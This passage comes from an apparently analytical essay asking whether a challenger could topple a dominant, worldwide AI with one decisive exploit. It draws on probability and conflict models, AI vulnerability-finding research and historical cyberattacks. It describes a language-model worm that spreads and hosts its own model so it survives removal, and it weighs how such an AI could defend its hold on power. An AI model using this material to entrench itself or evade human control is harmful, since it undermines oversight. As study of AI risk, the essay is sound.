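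People can also change real-world rules after someone exploits them. Germany forged British banknotes during the Second World War in Operation Bernhard, and one commenter argued that a bolder version could have wrecked Britain's currency. Another replied that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth to its level a couple of years earlier, then issued notes that were harder to forge. A dominant AI that wrote its own rules could presumably change them even faster.

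### A thousand flaws and a small chance

The two sides of this argument are easier to compare with some arithmetic. Suppose a dominant AI has *N* flaws, and each has an independent chance *q* of allowing a decisive exploit. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

If there are *N* = 1,000 flaws and each independently has a one in 2,000 chance, *q*, of being decisive, the chance that at least one is decisive is about 39%. If *q* is one in 100,000, that chance is about 1%. When *q* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *N* × *q*, the expected number of decisive flaws.

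A larger attack surface increases the number of flaws, *N*, but it may also reduce *q*, the chance that any one flaw is decisive, because each flaw then affects a smaller share of the system. The dispute is therefore about how quickly *q* falls as *N* grows. The table shows the chance of at least one decisive flaw as *N* increases, starting from 1,000 flaws and a *q* of 0.0005.

| How *q* changes as *N* grows | 1,000 flaws | 10,000 flaws | 100,000 flaws |
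|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Falls in proportion to √*N* | 39% | 79% | 99% |
| Falls in proportion to *N* | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Falls in proportion to *N*² | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

Nobody has measured *q* for any real system of this kind, but it would fall if a larger share of the flaws each affected only one site. Suppose 990 of the AI's 1,000 flaws are local in this way and can never be decisive. The other ten are in software that every site uses, and each has a 5% chance of being decisive. The average *q* is still 0.0005, and the chance of at least one decisive flaw is about 40%.

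If the AI now builds more sites and gains 9,000 local flaws, the average *q* falls to a tenth of what it was, but the chance remains 40%. If it instead adds another piece of shared software with ten similar flaws, the chance rises to 64%. A challenger would therefore learn very little from the AI's total number of flaws and would have to count the shared ones.

The formula also assumes that the flaws are independent, so it probably overstates the challenger's chances. A common factor, such as how centralised the AI is, may affect whether each flaw is decisive. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI is so decentralised that none of its 1,000 flaws is decisive, and a 20% chance that each has a *q* of 0.0025. The average *q* is again 0.0005, but the chance of at least one decisive flaw is only 18%.

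The challenger still has to find the flaw before the AI does. If it has a 10% chance of doing so for any particular flaw, the original 39% falls to about 5%.

### Chains, spares and battlefields

Economists have studied how the arrangement of targets affects a contest between an attacker and a defender. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two ways a group's success can depend on its members' efforts. Under the weakest-link rule, the lowest effort determines the result. If each farmer on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the highest effort matters, as when several teams look for a lost child and one of them finds her.

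*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models attacks on two kinds of network. A weakest-link network fails if the attacker wins any target, while a best-shot network fails only if the attacker wins every target. The AI's data centres form a best-shot network if it can rebuild from any one of them. Its signing method, update channel and anything else every data centre needs form a weakest-link network if losing any one of them would stop the whole AI.

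A real system combines weakest-link networks, which fall if any target falls, with best-shot networks, which fall only if every target does. Kovenock and Roberson model a defender who must hold several such networks against an attacker who needs to defeat only one. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the attacker attacks at most one network, chosen at random. It attacks a single target in a weakest-link network and every target in a best-shot network.

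Suppose the AI needs five services to operate, such as electricity and communications, and each has four interchangeable suppliers. The challenger attacks every supplier and has an independent 30% chance of disabling each one. It then has a 0.8% chance of eliminating a particular service and a 4% chance of eliminating at least one of the five. If the AI needs fifty such services, the chance of eliminating at least one rises to 33%, which supports the claim that extra layers help the challenger. But a fifth supplier for each service would reduce that chance to 11%. If one of the fifty services has a single supplier and the others still have four, the chance is 53%. The AI's best use of spare resources would be to find that service and give it a backup.

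Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, reached a gloomier conclusion for defenders who must hold every front. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero even if it has an advantage at each one, and it sometimes surrenders without a fight. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, give the full equilibrium for a model in which a side's chance of winning each front equals its share of the total resources spent there. If winning is worth *V* times as much to the defender as to the attacker, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero once there are more than *V* + 1 fronts, and it then defends itself only some of the time.

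For a *V* of 10, these formulas give the defender an 83% chance of holding two fronts, 32% for twelve and under 4% for 101. How much extra fronts help a challenger depends on the resources needed for defence, because the defender gives up when holding every front would take more than it is worth. A dominant AI with many guards that take few resources to run would value those resources much less relative to staying in power, which has the same effect as a higher *V*. If *V* is 1,000, the defender holds all 101 fronts about 90% of the time.

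The model also predicts that the attacker will attack every front, because each extra unit of effort on the same front achieves less. If the side that puts more effort into a front always wins it, the theory predicts that the attacker will attack at most one. Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions with 96 students, who attacked or defended four fronts. Even in the version where the model predicts attacks on all four, the attackers chose at most one front more than half the time, and all four less than a quarter of the time. They may have found it natural to concentrate on one front when a single success was enough.

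For a struggle over many separate places in which every win counts a little, the Colonel Blotto game is a better model than either rule. The game goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. Each side divides a fixed force among several battlefields, whichever side sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it, and both sides try to win as many as they can.

In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010) let the players add battlefields before the fight. The weaker player chooses to add some if it is far enough behind, while the stronger player never does. More battlefields spread the stronger player's forces more thinly, so the weaker player more often has the larger force on at least one of them.

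The Blotto game gives the clearest formal argument that a larger attack surface helps the weaker side, but the help is limited. Suppose an AI spreads 100 units of force evenly over ten battlefields. A challenger with 10 units can match it on one battlefield but can't win any. With 100 battlefields, the AI has one unit on each, and the challenger can win nine by placing 1.1 units on each of them, although a sensible AI would vary its forces to make this harder. The AI still holds the other 91. If the nine it lost are supply depots, it has lost some supplies. But if one of them is the only place that can issue updates, losing it matters far more than losing the others, and the contest is no longer a Blotto game.

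### Searching the same surface

The dominant AI can look for flaws too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, concluded that when both sides put more effort into a conflict, in many cases this helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

They illustrate the idea with a border wall. A defender who can afford to wall off only half the border gains little, because the attacker can go around the end. With twice the money, the defender can close the whole border. More generally, the attacker can exploit gaps in the defence until the defender invests enough to cover everything.

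In their model of a ground invasion, the defender spreads its forces evenly along the front because it doesn't know where the attacker will strike. Suppose the front has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of force, and an attacker needs a local advantage of more than two to one to break through. With three units on each side, the attacker can send one full unit to each of three points, where it meets only 0.3 units, and a total of 1.2 units get through. With five units on each side, the defender has 0.5 units at every point and no attackers get through. This is a reasonable model of guards around a dominant AI's buildings, and such an AI could probably afford enough guards.

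For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe count zero-days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system contains *N* flaws, and the two sides discover *A* and *D* of them at random, the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

zero-days. The table applies this to a system with 1,000 flaws. In the last column, the challenger can search only a tenth as hard as the dominant AI.

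| Flaws the AI finds | Challenger's zero-days with equal effort | Challenger's zero-days with a tenth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 |
| 500 | 250 | 25 |
| 900 | 90 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The challenger does best when the AI has found half the flaws. At that point, a challenger with a tenth of the AI's effort holds 25 zero-days. If each flaw again has a 0.0005 chance of being decisive, the challenger has about a 1.2% chance of holding a decisive one, compared with a 39% chance that one exists somewhere in the system.

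The same formula applies if the attack surface grows but neither side searches any harder. Suppose the system grows from 1,000 flaws to 10,000, while the AI still finds 500 and the challenger 50. The AI now covers a smaller share of the flaws, so the challenger's zero-days increase from 25 to 47.5. They can never exceed 50, however large the system becomes. If *q* stays the same, the challenger's chance of holding a decisive flaw almost doubles to 2.3%, but if *q* falls to a tenth, the chance drops to 0.2%. Extra flaws therefore help a challenger with limited search time much less than the table of *N* and *q* suggests.

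Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender, so a challenger would benefit from using unusual search methods. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, in which case fixing them does little to stop attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible at low levels of effort, but it stops being true once the defender finds most of the flaws.

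The AI may be unable to find most of the flaws if it has blind spots. Suppose its methods can never recognise 20 of the 1,000 flaws. Even if it fixes all the others, a challenger that discovers 50 of the 1,000 at random would find one of those 20 on average.

An AI that tests itself mostly against itself may never try the attack that beats it, and KataGo's training is an example. KataGo's main developer explains in the chess discussion that the program sometimes practises with one side searching up to eight times as much as the other. If the stronger side discovers a trick that works too well, the weaker side soon learns to avoid it, because both use the same neural network. This should remove many exploits, but KataGo's practice games still left it open to the ring attack.

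More effort on both sides doesn't always end up helping the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a ship. If the attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among them, the expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

where *P* is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile and *Q* is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Suppose *P* is 80%, *Q* is 100%, and the defender has two interceptors for each missile. Ten missiles would produce 0.4 hits on average, and a thousand missiles would produce 40. The defender would struggle to build a solid wall of interceptors, since they would get in one another's way.

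A missile attack on a data centre might work similarly. But a dominant AI could have many more interceptors than its challenger had missiles. With ten interceptors for each missile, only about one missile in ten million would get through if the interceptors failed independently.

### Which side gains from AI that finds flaws?

AI systems already search for software flaws on behalf of both attackers and defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Google's Big Sleep agent found its first real-world vulnerability in late 2024. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition that ended in August 2025, in which AI systems could find, exploit and patch flaws in real open-source projects without human help. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Mozilla's May 2026 account of using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to harden its Firefox browser.

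It is uncertain which side gains more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI that finds flaws quickly can help an attacker exploit them or a defender fix them first. So far, AI has mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or more widespread rather than creating new ones. The report adds that defenders of critical services are slow to adopt AI tools because they have no standard way to check that the tools are reliable. Attackers have less need for that assurance, because they can use even a tool that fails nine times out of ten.

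*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites recent predictions that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. Agents can try many attacks in parallel, so attacks that would once have taken people too long become worthwhile. Current defences search for flaws but are poor at predicting how attackers will use them. The paper therefore recommends that defenders run attacking agents against their own systems, much as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

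*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) also finds defenders at a disadvantage for now. Language models can write a convincing but false report of a flaw in seconds, and a human expert may spend hours or days checking it. Attackers can also hide new flaws in software fixes offered to overworked maintainers. Hiding a flaw this way costs the attacker about a thousandth of what it costs to defend against, according to research the paper cites, and automated checks catch only around 62% of attempts. Defensive AI might restore the balance in the long run, according to the paper, though attackers can trick defensive agents too.

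Many of these disadvantages come from how people organise software today. A dominant AI wouldn't need volunteers to read bug reports, and it could refuse fixes from strangers. It would still have to test its own repairs, since a bad patch could shut down a power station just as an attack could. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes poorly funded organisations with old systems, which face better-equipped attackers but can't use AI defences. If a dominant AI still relied on some old, human-run mines or waterworks, they would probably be the easiest places to attack. An attack on them would tend to do only local damage, unless the AI had no other source for what they supplied.

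After finding a flaw, a defender must also write a fix and install it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well language models research software vulnerabilities, cites one study that found leading models' patches are often flawed. It also cites work by Epoch AI on the patch gap, the period between the release of a fix and its installation, which even freely downloadable models can exploit. During that period, the fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. A dominant AI could install fixes on its own machines much sooner than millions of separate owners do, but it would still have a patch gap if it tried each update on a few sites first.

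*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a race between attackers and repairs in which attackers who use an open flaw attract others. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than defenders both discover and patch flaws. In a simplified version, the attackers using a flaw multiply at a continuous rate *g* per day, and defenders close flaws at a rate *r* per day. The average number of attackers when a flaw closes is then *r* / (*r* − *g*) times the starting number. If *r* is 0.2, this multiple is 2 when *g* is 0.1, 20 when *g* is 0.19, and infinite once *g* reaches 0.2.

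Most flaws still close quickly in this model, and the explosion comes from a few that stay open unusually long. A challenger hoping for one decisive exploit needs one of those long-lived flaws rather than a large number of attackers. Speeding up the average repair would do little to stop the challenger if the AI's methods kept missing the same kind of flaw.

If attack and defence speed up equally, the number of open flaws may not change. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) compares a world without AI to one in which AI makes both sides four times as fast, and finds the same long-run distribution of open flaws in both. For example, about 20 flaws are open at any time whether five appear each week and stay open for four weeks, or 20 appear each week and stay open for one. The challenger would have the same number of flaws to choose from but only a quarter of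 the time to use each one, and its human allies would still take as long to get ready.

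## What have single blows done to real opponents that could recover?

Real attackers have also had to use their exploits before the other side recovered, and few have managed it. One exploit cut criminals off from about 1.6 million infected computers, but they were back within ten months. Another wiped almost every computer at a giant shipping company, which rebuilt most of its network in ten days. Reading Germany's Enigma messages probably affected a war more than any other exploit, and it worked because Germany never found out and so didn't fix the weakness.

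We can't estimate a success rate from these five cases. They are well known because the damage was large and somebody later described it, so they leave out failed exploits, exploits that are still secret, and most of the small organisations that an attack destroyed. The opponents were people or fixed programs, and none could redesign itself or had anything like the power of a dominant AI.

The table judges each case by the three conditions for a decisive exploit.

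| Case | Reach | Duration | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Every copy that made one particular check | For as long as researchers keep a web address online | Ended the main outbreak, but altered copies kept spreading |
| Emotet, 2021 | The servers and infected computers, but not all the operators or their allies | About ten months | None that lasted |
| NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | Nearly the whole computer network | About ten days for most systems | None |
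| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 of almost 9,000 centrifuges | Months | Slowed the plant's expansion |
| Enigma, to 1945 | Much of Germany's secret radio traffic | Years, with gaps | Helped much larger forces to win |

### A web address that stopped a worm

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began to spread through a flaw in Windows. It encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It disrupted hospitals across Britain and hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

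MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is Marcus Hutchins's first-hand account of how he stopped a worm that had infected hospitals. He ran a copy of the worm on a test machine and saw it try to contact a web address that nobody owned. He had registered several thousand other addresses over the previous year, and he registered this one so that he could count the infected computers.

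An employee then wrongly told Hutchins that registering the address had set off the encryption. Registering it had stopped the encryption, because every copy of WannaCry tried to reach the address before doing anything else and shut down if it connected. Hutchins confirmed this by blocking the address on his test machine and running the worm again, which encrypted his files.

He suspects that the worm's makers wanted to hide it from researchers. Some test systems answer every request, even one sent to an address that doesn't exist, so an answer from an unregistered address would reveal a test system. Necurs, another malicious program, runs the same check with five random addresses. WannaCry's makers used a single fixed address, so whoever registered it could shut down all the copies. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) adds that researchers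 register such addresses so often that someone was bound to register this one.

This is about as far as an exploit can reach. Hutchins didn't need to know where the copies of WannaCry were, and having a thousand times as many copies would have made no difference. But he couldn't unlock the files it had already encrypted, and he warned that the attackers only had to remove the check and try again.

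In the following days, someone released a few new versions that checked other addresses, but researchers registered those too. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) records one such registration on May 15, after which about one infected computer per second contacted the new address. According to Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* (2019), the worm's makers apparently updated it only twice and then gave up.

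Copies without a working check appeared anyway. SME Channels reports that the most common one dates from two days after the original outbreak. The security company Sophos analysed 2,725 variants from late 2018 and found that all of them bypassed the check, but nearly all were too damaged to encrypt anything. Andrew Brandt of Sophos suggested to SearchSecurity that incomplete copying between machines might have caused the damage, though he hadn't observed this. In August 2019 alone, Sophos blocked 4.3 million attempts by these variants to spread, whereas it had detected the original worm only 40 times in its earlier sample.

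So the exploit eliminated the copies that had the flaw and left only those without it, possibly without anyone planning it. A dominant AI would presumably remove such a flaw on purpose and much faster, but only if something outside the exploit's reach could still act, because a copy of WannaCry that has shut down can't edit itself. The challenger would also have to keep the exploit working. Sophos warns that the harmful versions could start spreading again if the registrations of the original addresses ever lapsed.

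### A worm without a switch

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that would be much harder to stop. It runs on a language model and devises a new attack for each computer it encounters. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 computers, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 computers, or about 62%.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a computer succeeded, but after a failure, other copies of the worm would try again in a different way. The researchers also included three machines with flaws made public only after the model's training ended. The worm could read published information about these flaws, and 41 of its 67 attempts on those machines succeeded.

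WannaCry depended on one Windows flaw, so one update was enough to protect a computer. Guan and colleagues' worm can use whatever flaws a computer has. It has no central server. When it captures a machine with a powerful enough graphics processor, it installs its own copy of the language model there, and worms on weaker machines send their queries to that copy. If a defender removes one of the machines running the model, the worm can use another.

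The evidence for this last ability is weaker than for the rest. To run several experiments at once, the team supplied the worm's reasoning from a shared pool of processors, so the main runs had a single point of failure. In a separate test, the worm set up its language model on a new machine and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

The network was also an easy target. Every computer had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could connect to all the others. Even so, the worm took about five days to spread to half of the 33 machines, because it had to query its language model hundreds of times per target. WannaCry, which did no reasoning, spread far faster. Defenders of a real network would therefore have days to notice this worm and isolate it, at least until the models get faster.

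A dominant AI would probably resemble Guan and colleagues' worm more than WannaCry. A challenger couldn't count on finding a careless check that every copy makes, but the copies would still share a language model. Experiments on spreading attacks between AI agents suggest that a message that misleads one copy could mislead many others. However, the worm can rewrite its own code, so a copy that survived such an attack might be able to pass on a defence, though nobody has published a test of this.

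### The botnet that came back through a friend

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Emotet appeared in 2014 and grew into one of the largest. Its operators made money by letting other criminals install malware on the infected computers. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that Emotet used several hundred servers around the world, which had different functions partly to help the botnet survive takedown attempts.

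In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of these servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that they replaced the malware on the servers with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update from the botnet, and it stopped them from communicating with Emotet's operators. About 1.6 million computers appeared to have been part of the botnet in the preceding months. In April the police removed Emotet from all the computers they could reach.

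This was a thorough attack on the machines. All 1.6 million computers trusted the same source of updates, so the attack didn't depend on finding a flaw in each one. But the botnet also included people who knew how to build another. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told Lyngaas of CyberScoop at the time that success often depends on detaining the main operators for a long time.

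Emotet returned in November 2021. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had survived an attempt by Microsoft and the US military to disrupt it in 2020. It had also been one of Emotet's customers, and the police file that uninstalled Emotet had left other malware in place. Emotet may therefore have originally installed TrickBot on some of the computers that later helped revive Emotet.

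People who had prospered under a dominant AI might revive it in much the same way.

The new version of Emotet used different encryption, and its operators later added tools for telling real victims from researchers. But it grew back slowly. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected computers between November and early March, roughly 8% of the earlier total, though over a shorter period. Most of that growth came after mid-January, a year after the takedown.

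A change that Microsoft made to Office did Emotet more lasting harm than the takedown. The botnet had spread mainly through macros, small programs hidden in Word and Excel files. In July 2022 Microsoft blocked macros in files from the internet, and new infections fell sharply. WeLiveSecurity (2023) describes three campaigns in which the operators tried other methods, with little apparent success, before they went quiet in April 2023. The takedown had removed the infected computers, but Microsoft's change made it hard to infect new ones. Microsoft could do this because it controlled the software that Emotet's victims used, and a challenger would rarely have that kind of control over a dominant AI's surroundings.

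### Maersk's last surviving copy

On June 27, 2017, a few weeks after WannaCry, a program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't get their files back by paying. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. One victim was Maersk, a Danish company that handled nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping and had little to do with the conflict in Ukraine.

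Andy Greenberg, writing in Wired in 2018, traced Maersk's infection to a single computer in its Odesa office. The computer ran a Ukrainian accounting program, and the attackers had taken over that program's updates. Within hours, screens were going dark throughout the company, and lorries were queuing outside its ports because the gates no longer worked.

Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but it couldn't find a backup of its domain controllers, the machines that record who may log in to what. It had about 150 of these, all holding the same information, so any of them could replace the others. This protected Maersk well against a fire or a broken disk, but NotPetya wiped them all at almost the same time, and the company could not rebuild the network without at least one.

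Staff phoned office after office until they found one intact controller in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before NotPetya arrived. The internet connection there was too slow to send the data, and nobody in the office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the disk to a colleague, who took it to England.

Maersk's escape was only partly luck, because a company with 150 controllers in offices around the world will quite often have one offline. If each controller has an independent 1% chance of being disconnected when an attack arrives, the chance that at least one is disconnected is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. A challenger would therefore have to account for a dominant AI's broken and forgotten machines as well as its planned backups.

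Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. During that time it handled only about 20% less cargo than usual, because employees took bookings on their personal phones and worked out by hand what to load. The attack cost Maersk up to $300 million. To take advantage of the attack, a rival shipping company would have needed to take over Maersk's customers within those ten days, and none was prepared to.

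The ships, cranes and employees had survived, which made the recovery much easier. A dominant AI with no human staff might have nobody to keep things running by hand. If its machines couldn't work without its instructions, an attack like NotPetya could reduce its output by far more than 20%.

NotPetya did the most damage in Ukraine, but it did not decide anything there either. It hit banks, hospitals, airports and almost every government department, and Greenberg cites an estimate that it wiped a tenth of the country's computers. The government recovered, and Russia gained no territory from the attack.

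### A thousand centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet was a malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on behalf of the United States and Israel. The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the kind needed for nuclear fuel or weapons. Stuxnet made them spin too fast or too slowly while hiding this from the operators.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from international inspectors' reports. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, or 12% of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. By August 2010, the worst-hit part of the plant had still not returned to its earlier level. But the whole plant produced enriched uranium faster during the three months around the breakdown than it had before, and kept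 up the higher rate afterwards.

Iran had planned for centrifuges to fail, though not for Stuxnet. It used an old, unreliable design, and officials told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% could fail in a year. At that rate, the plant would lose almost 900 a year without any sabotage. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Iran could make centrifuges faster than they broke. A protection system sealed off any malfunctioning centrifuge so that engineers could replace it while the rest kept running.

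These habits also helped the attackers, because broken centrifuges aroused little suspicion. An earlier and much more complicated version of Stuxnet had targeted the protection system. According to Langner, Iran could not have kept enriching uranium for long without this system. But it is unknown how much damage the earlier version did, and the attackers later switched to the simpler method.

The loss may have hurt Iran's reserves more than its output. The Iran Times quotes a later estimate by the same institute that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. Iran had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. If the estimate is right, Stuxnet used up between a fifth and a half of what remained.

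Researchers disagree about whether Stuxnet did even that much. Langner cautions that the problems at Natanz could in theory have had another cause. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and thinks the attack may have helped Iran on balance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her explanation that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, while other countries wrongly believed it had suffered a major setback and let it "progress quietly".

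The institute concluded in 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Albright and colleagues point out that the attackers may not have wanted to destroy the whole plant. If they wanted to destroy a limited number of centrifuges and stay undiscovered for a long time, they may have succeeded for a while. We therefore can't infer from Stuxnet how much damage an all-out attack would have done, but it does show that an attacker who wants to stay hidden may have to settle for damage the victim can absorb.

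### Enigma and the value of not being noticed

The codebreakers who read Germany's Enigma messages avoided this problem because they didn't need to damage anything. The Enigma machine scrambled messages using a set of rotating wheels. Its operators changed the settings daily, and Germany's commanders trusted it with orders to submarines, aircraft and armies. Polish mathematicians reconstructed the machine in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park then read a growing share of the messages.

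Enigma had one flaw in that it never encoded a letter as itself. If a codebreaker guessed that a message contained the German for "weather report", she could rule out every position where a letter of the phrase lined up with the same letter in the coded text. German operators made such guesses easier by using the same phrases day after day.

Germany could have repaired Enigma at any time if it had known that the British were reading its messages, so the British tried to hide this. Before attacking a supply ship they had found through Enigma, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the crew to see, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft. The German navy more than once suspected a breach and investigated, but its experts concluded that the machine was secure.

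Routine improvements were more dangerous to the codebreakers than these investigations. In December 1938, Germany gave operators five wheels to choose from instead of three. Operators still used three at a time, so the number of possible arrangements rose from 6 to 60, and the Poles could no longer read most of the messages. In February 1942, the navy gave its Atlantic submarines a machine with a fourth wheel. Bletchley could not read the submarines' messages for about ten months, until it could use codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking submarine.

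Historians disagree about how much the codebreaking helped the Allies. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British intelligence, estimated that it shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. He thought the Allies would still have won without it, but that they would have lost more ships to German submarines, taken longer to win in North Africa, and had to postpone the invasion of France.

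Such an estimate depends on what else would have happened in those extra years. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States had a working atomic bomb by July. If the Americans had been willing to use it on Germany, the war in Europe could hardly have lasted another four years. Clay Blair also argued, in *Hitler's U-Boat War*, that the submarines never came close to cutting off Britain, in which case the codebreakers had a smaller disaster to prevent.

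In *Intelligence in War* (2003), John Keegan argued that commanders who know the enemy's plans rarely win unless they also have enough force to act on that knowledge. His best example is Crete, where the British commander knew from decoded messages roughly when and where German paratroopers would land in May 1941. The Germans still captured the island in less than two weeks.

Even on Hinsley's estimate, the exploit needed a powerful side to use it. By 1944 the Allies had far more ships, aircraft and fuel than Germany, and Enigma helped them use these well. A challenger that could read a dominant AI's orders would be more like Britain on Crete. It might know exactly what was coming and be unable to stop it. It could also use the knowledge to stay hidden while it grew, so a long-lasting secret exploit would be more useful to it than a brief, spectacular one.

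Britain kept the codebreaking secret until the 1970s. A historian listing successful exploits in 1965 would probably have left out the most important one, and today's lists may have similar gaps.

### Can cyber operations decide a conflict?

Gartzke argued in 2013 that cyberattacks achieve little unless other kinds of force follow, and his argument has held up fairly well. Jon Lindsay reached a similar conclusion from Stuxnet in the same year. Developing such a weapon took so much skill and preparation that cyber operations seemed to give stronger countries a slight advantage, contrary to the common view that they help weaker ones.

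In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of more than 1,800 cyberattacks in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 with the fighting on the ground. When one side fired, the other tended to fire back, but cyberattacks had no clear effect on the fighting. Most of these attacks were minor, such as making a website unavailable, so the study reveals little about what a severe one could do.

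Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a tougher test. About an hour before it began, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's army relied on for some of its communications. The plan was nearly ideal for conversion, because it combined a surprise attack on communications with an army ready to cross the border. But Ukrainian units had other ways to communicate, and Starlink satellite terminals began arriving within days. Russia failed to take Kyiv. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment concluded later that year that cyberattacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly and had achieved very little since.

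In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million customers. The company restored its services in about eight days, and the front line in the war with Russia barely moved in that time.

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers an explanation for such disappointing results. An attacker who works through someone else's systems wants to act quickly, cause severe damage and stay in control of the effects, but improving one usually makes the others worse. Stuxnet's makers kept a good deal of control, but the work took years and did limited damage. NotPetya did enormous damage but escaped to companies such as Maersk, and even to firms in Russia. A challenger with years to prepare could give up speed, but it would still have to avoid destroying the hospitals and power stations that its human allies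 need.

All this research concerns countries with human soldiers, and it covers no case in which an attacker tried to destroy everything its opponent could rebuild from. The best counterexamples are some smaller organisations that have suffered such attacks.

The company Code Spaces stored software projects for its customers. In June 2014, an intruder gained access to the control panel for its rented Amazon servers and demanded money. When the staff tried to regain control, the intruder deleted most of the company's data and backups. Code Spaces had described some of the backups as off-site, but the intruder could delete them from the same control panel. The attack took about twelve hours, and the company announced that it would close.

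DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that let web browsers check that a site is genuine. In the summer of 2011, a hacker used its systems to issue hundreds of false ones, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September. Its computers still worked, but its business depended on the trust of a few other companies, which could withdraw it overnight. A dominant AI would be vulnerable to this only if it needed the cooperation of people or systems that it couldn't force to cooperate.

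On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at the same time. Israel had secretly sold Hezbollah the pagers with explosives inside. Hezbollah's walkie-talkies blew up the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Israeli air strikes killed Hezbollah's leader ten days after the first explosions, and Israel sent ground troops into Lebanon a few days later. By late November, Hezbollah had accepted a ceasefire on poor terms.

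Hezbollah had switched to pagers because it feared Israel was tracking its mobile phones, and the switch gave Israel a new weakness to exploit. The exploit hit much of the organisation at once, and Israel used the confusion well. But Israel was already the stronger side, with aircraft in range, before the pagers exploded, and Hezbollah still survived.

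## What would one blow against a globally spread AI have to hit?

A dominant AI with sites on every continent would be a far larger target than Maersk or Hezbollah. To stop it with one blow, a challenger would have to hit every site at once or something that all the sites need and can't quickly replace. The known ways of hitting every site are unreliable and would do enormous harm to people. Shared needs are better targets, but in most cases losing one would only weaken the AI, sometimes over several years.

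### Three ways to strike everywhere

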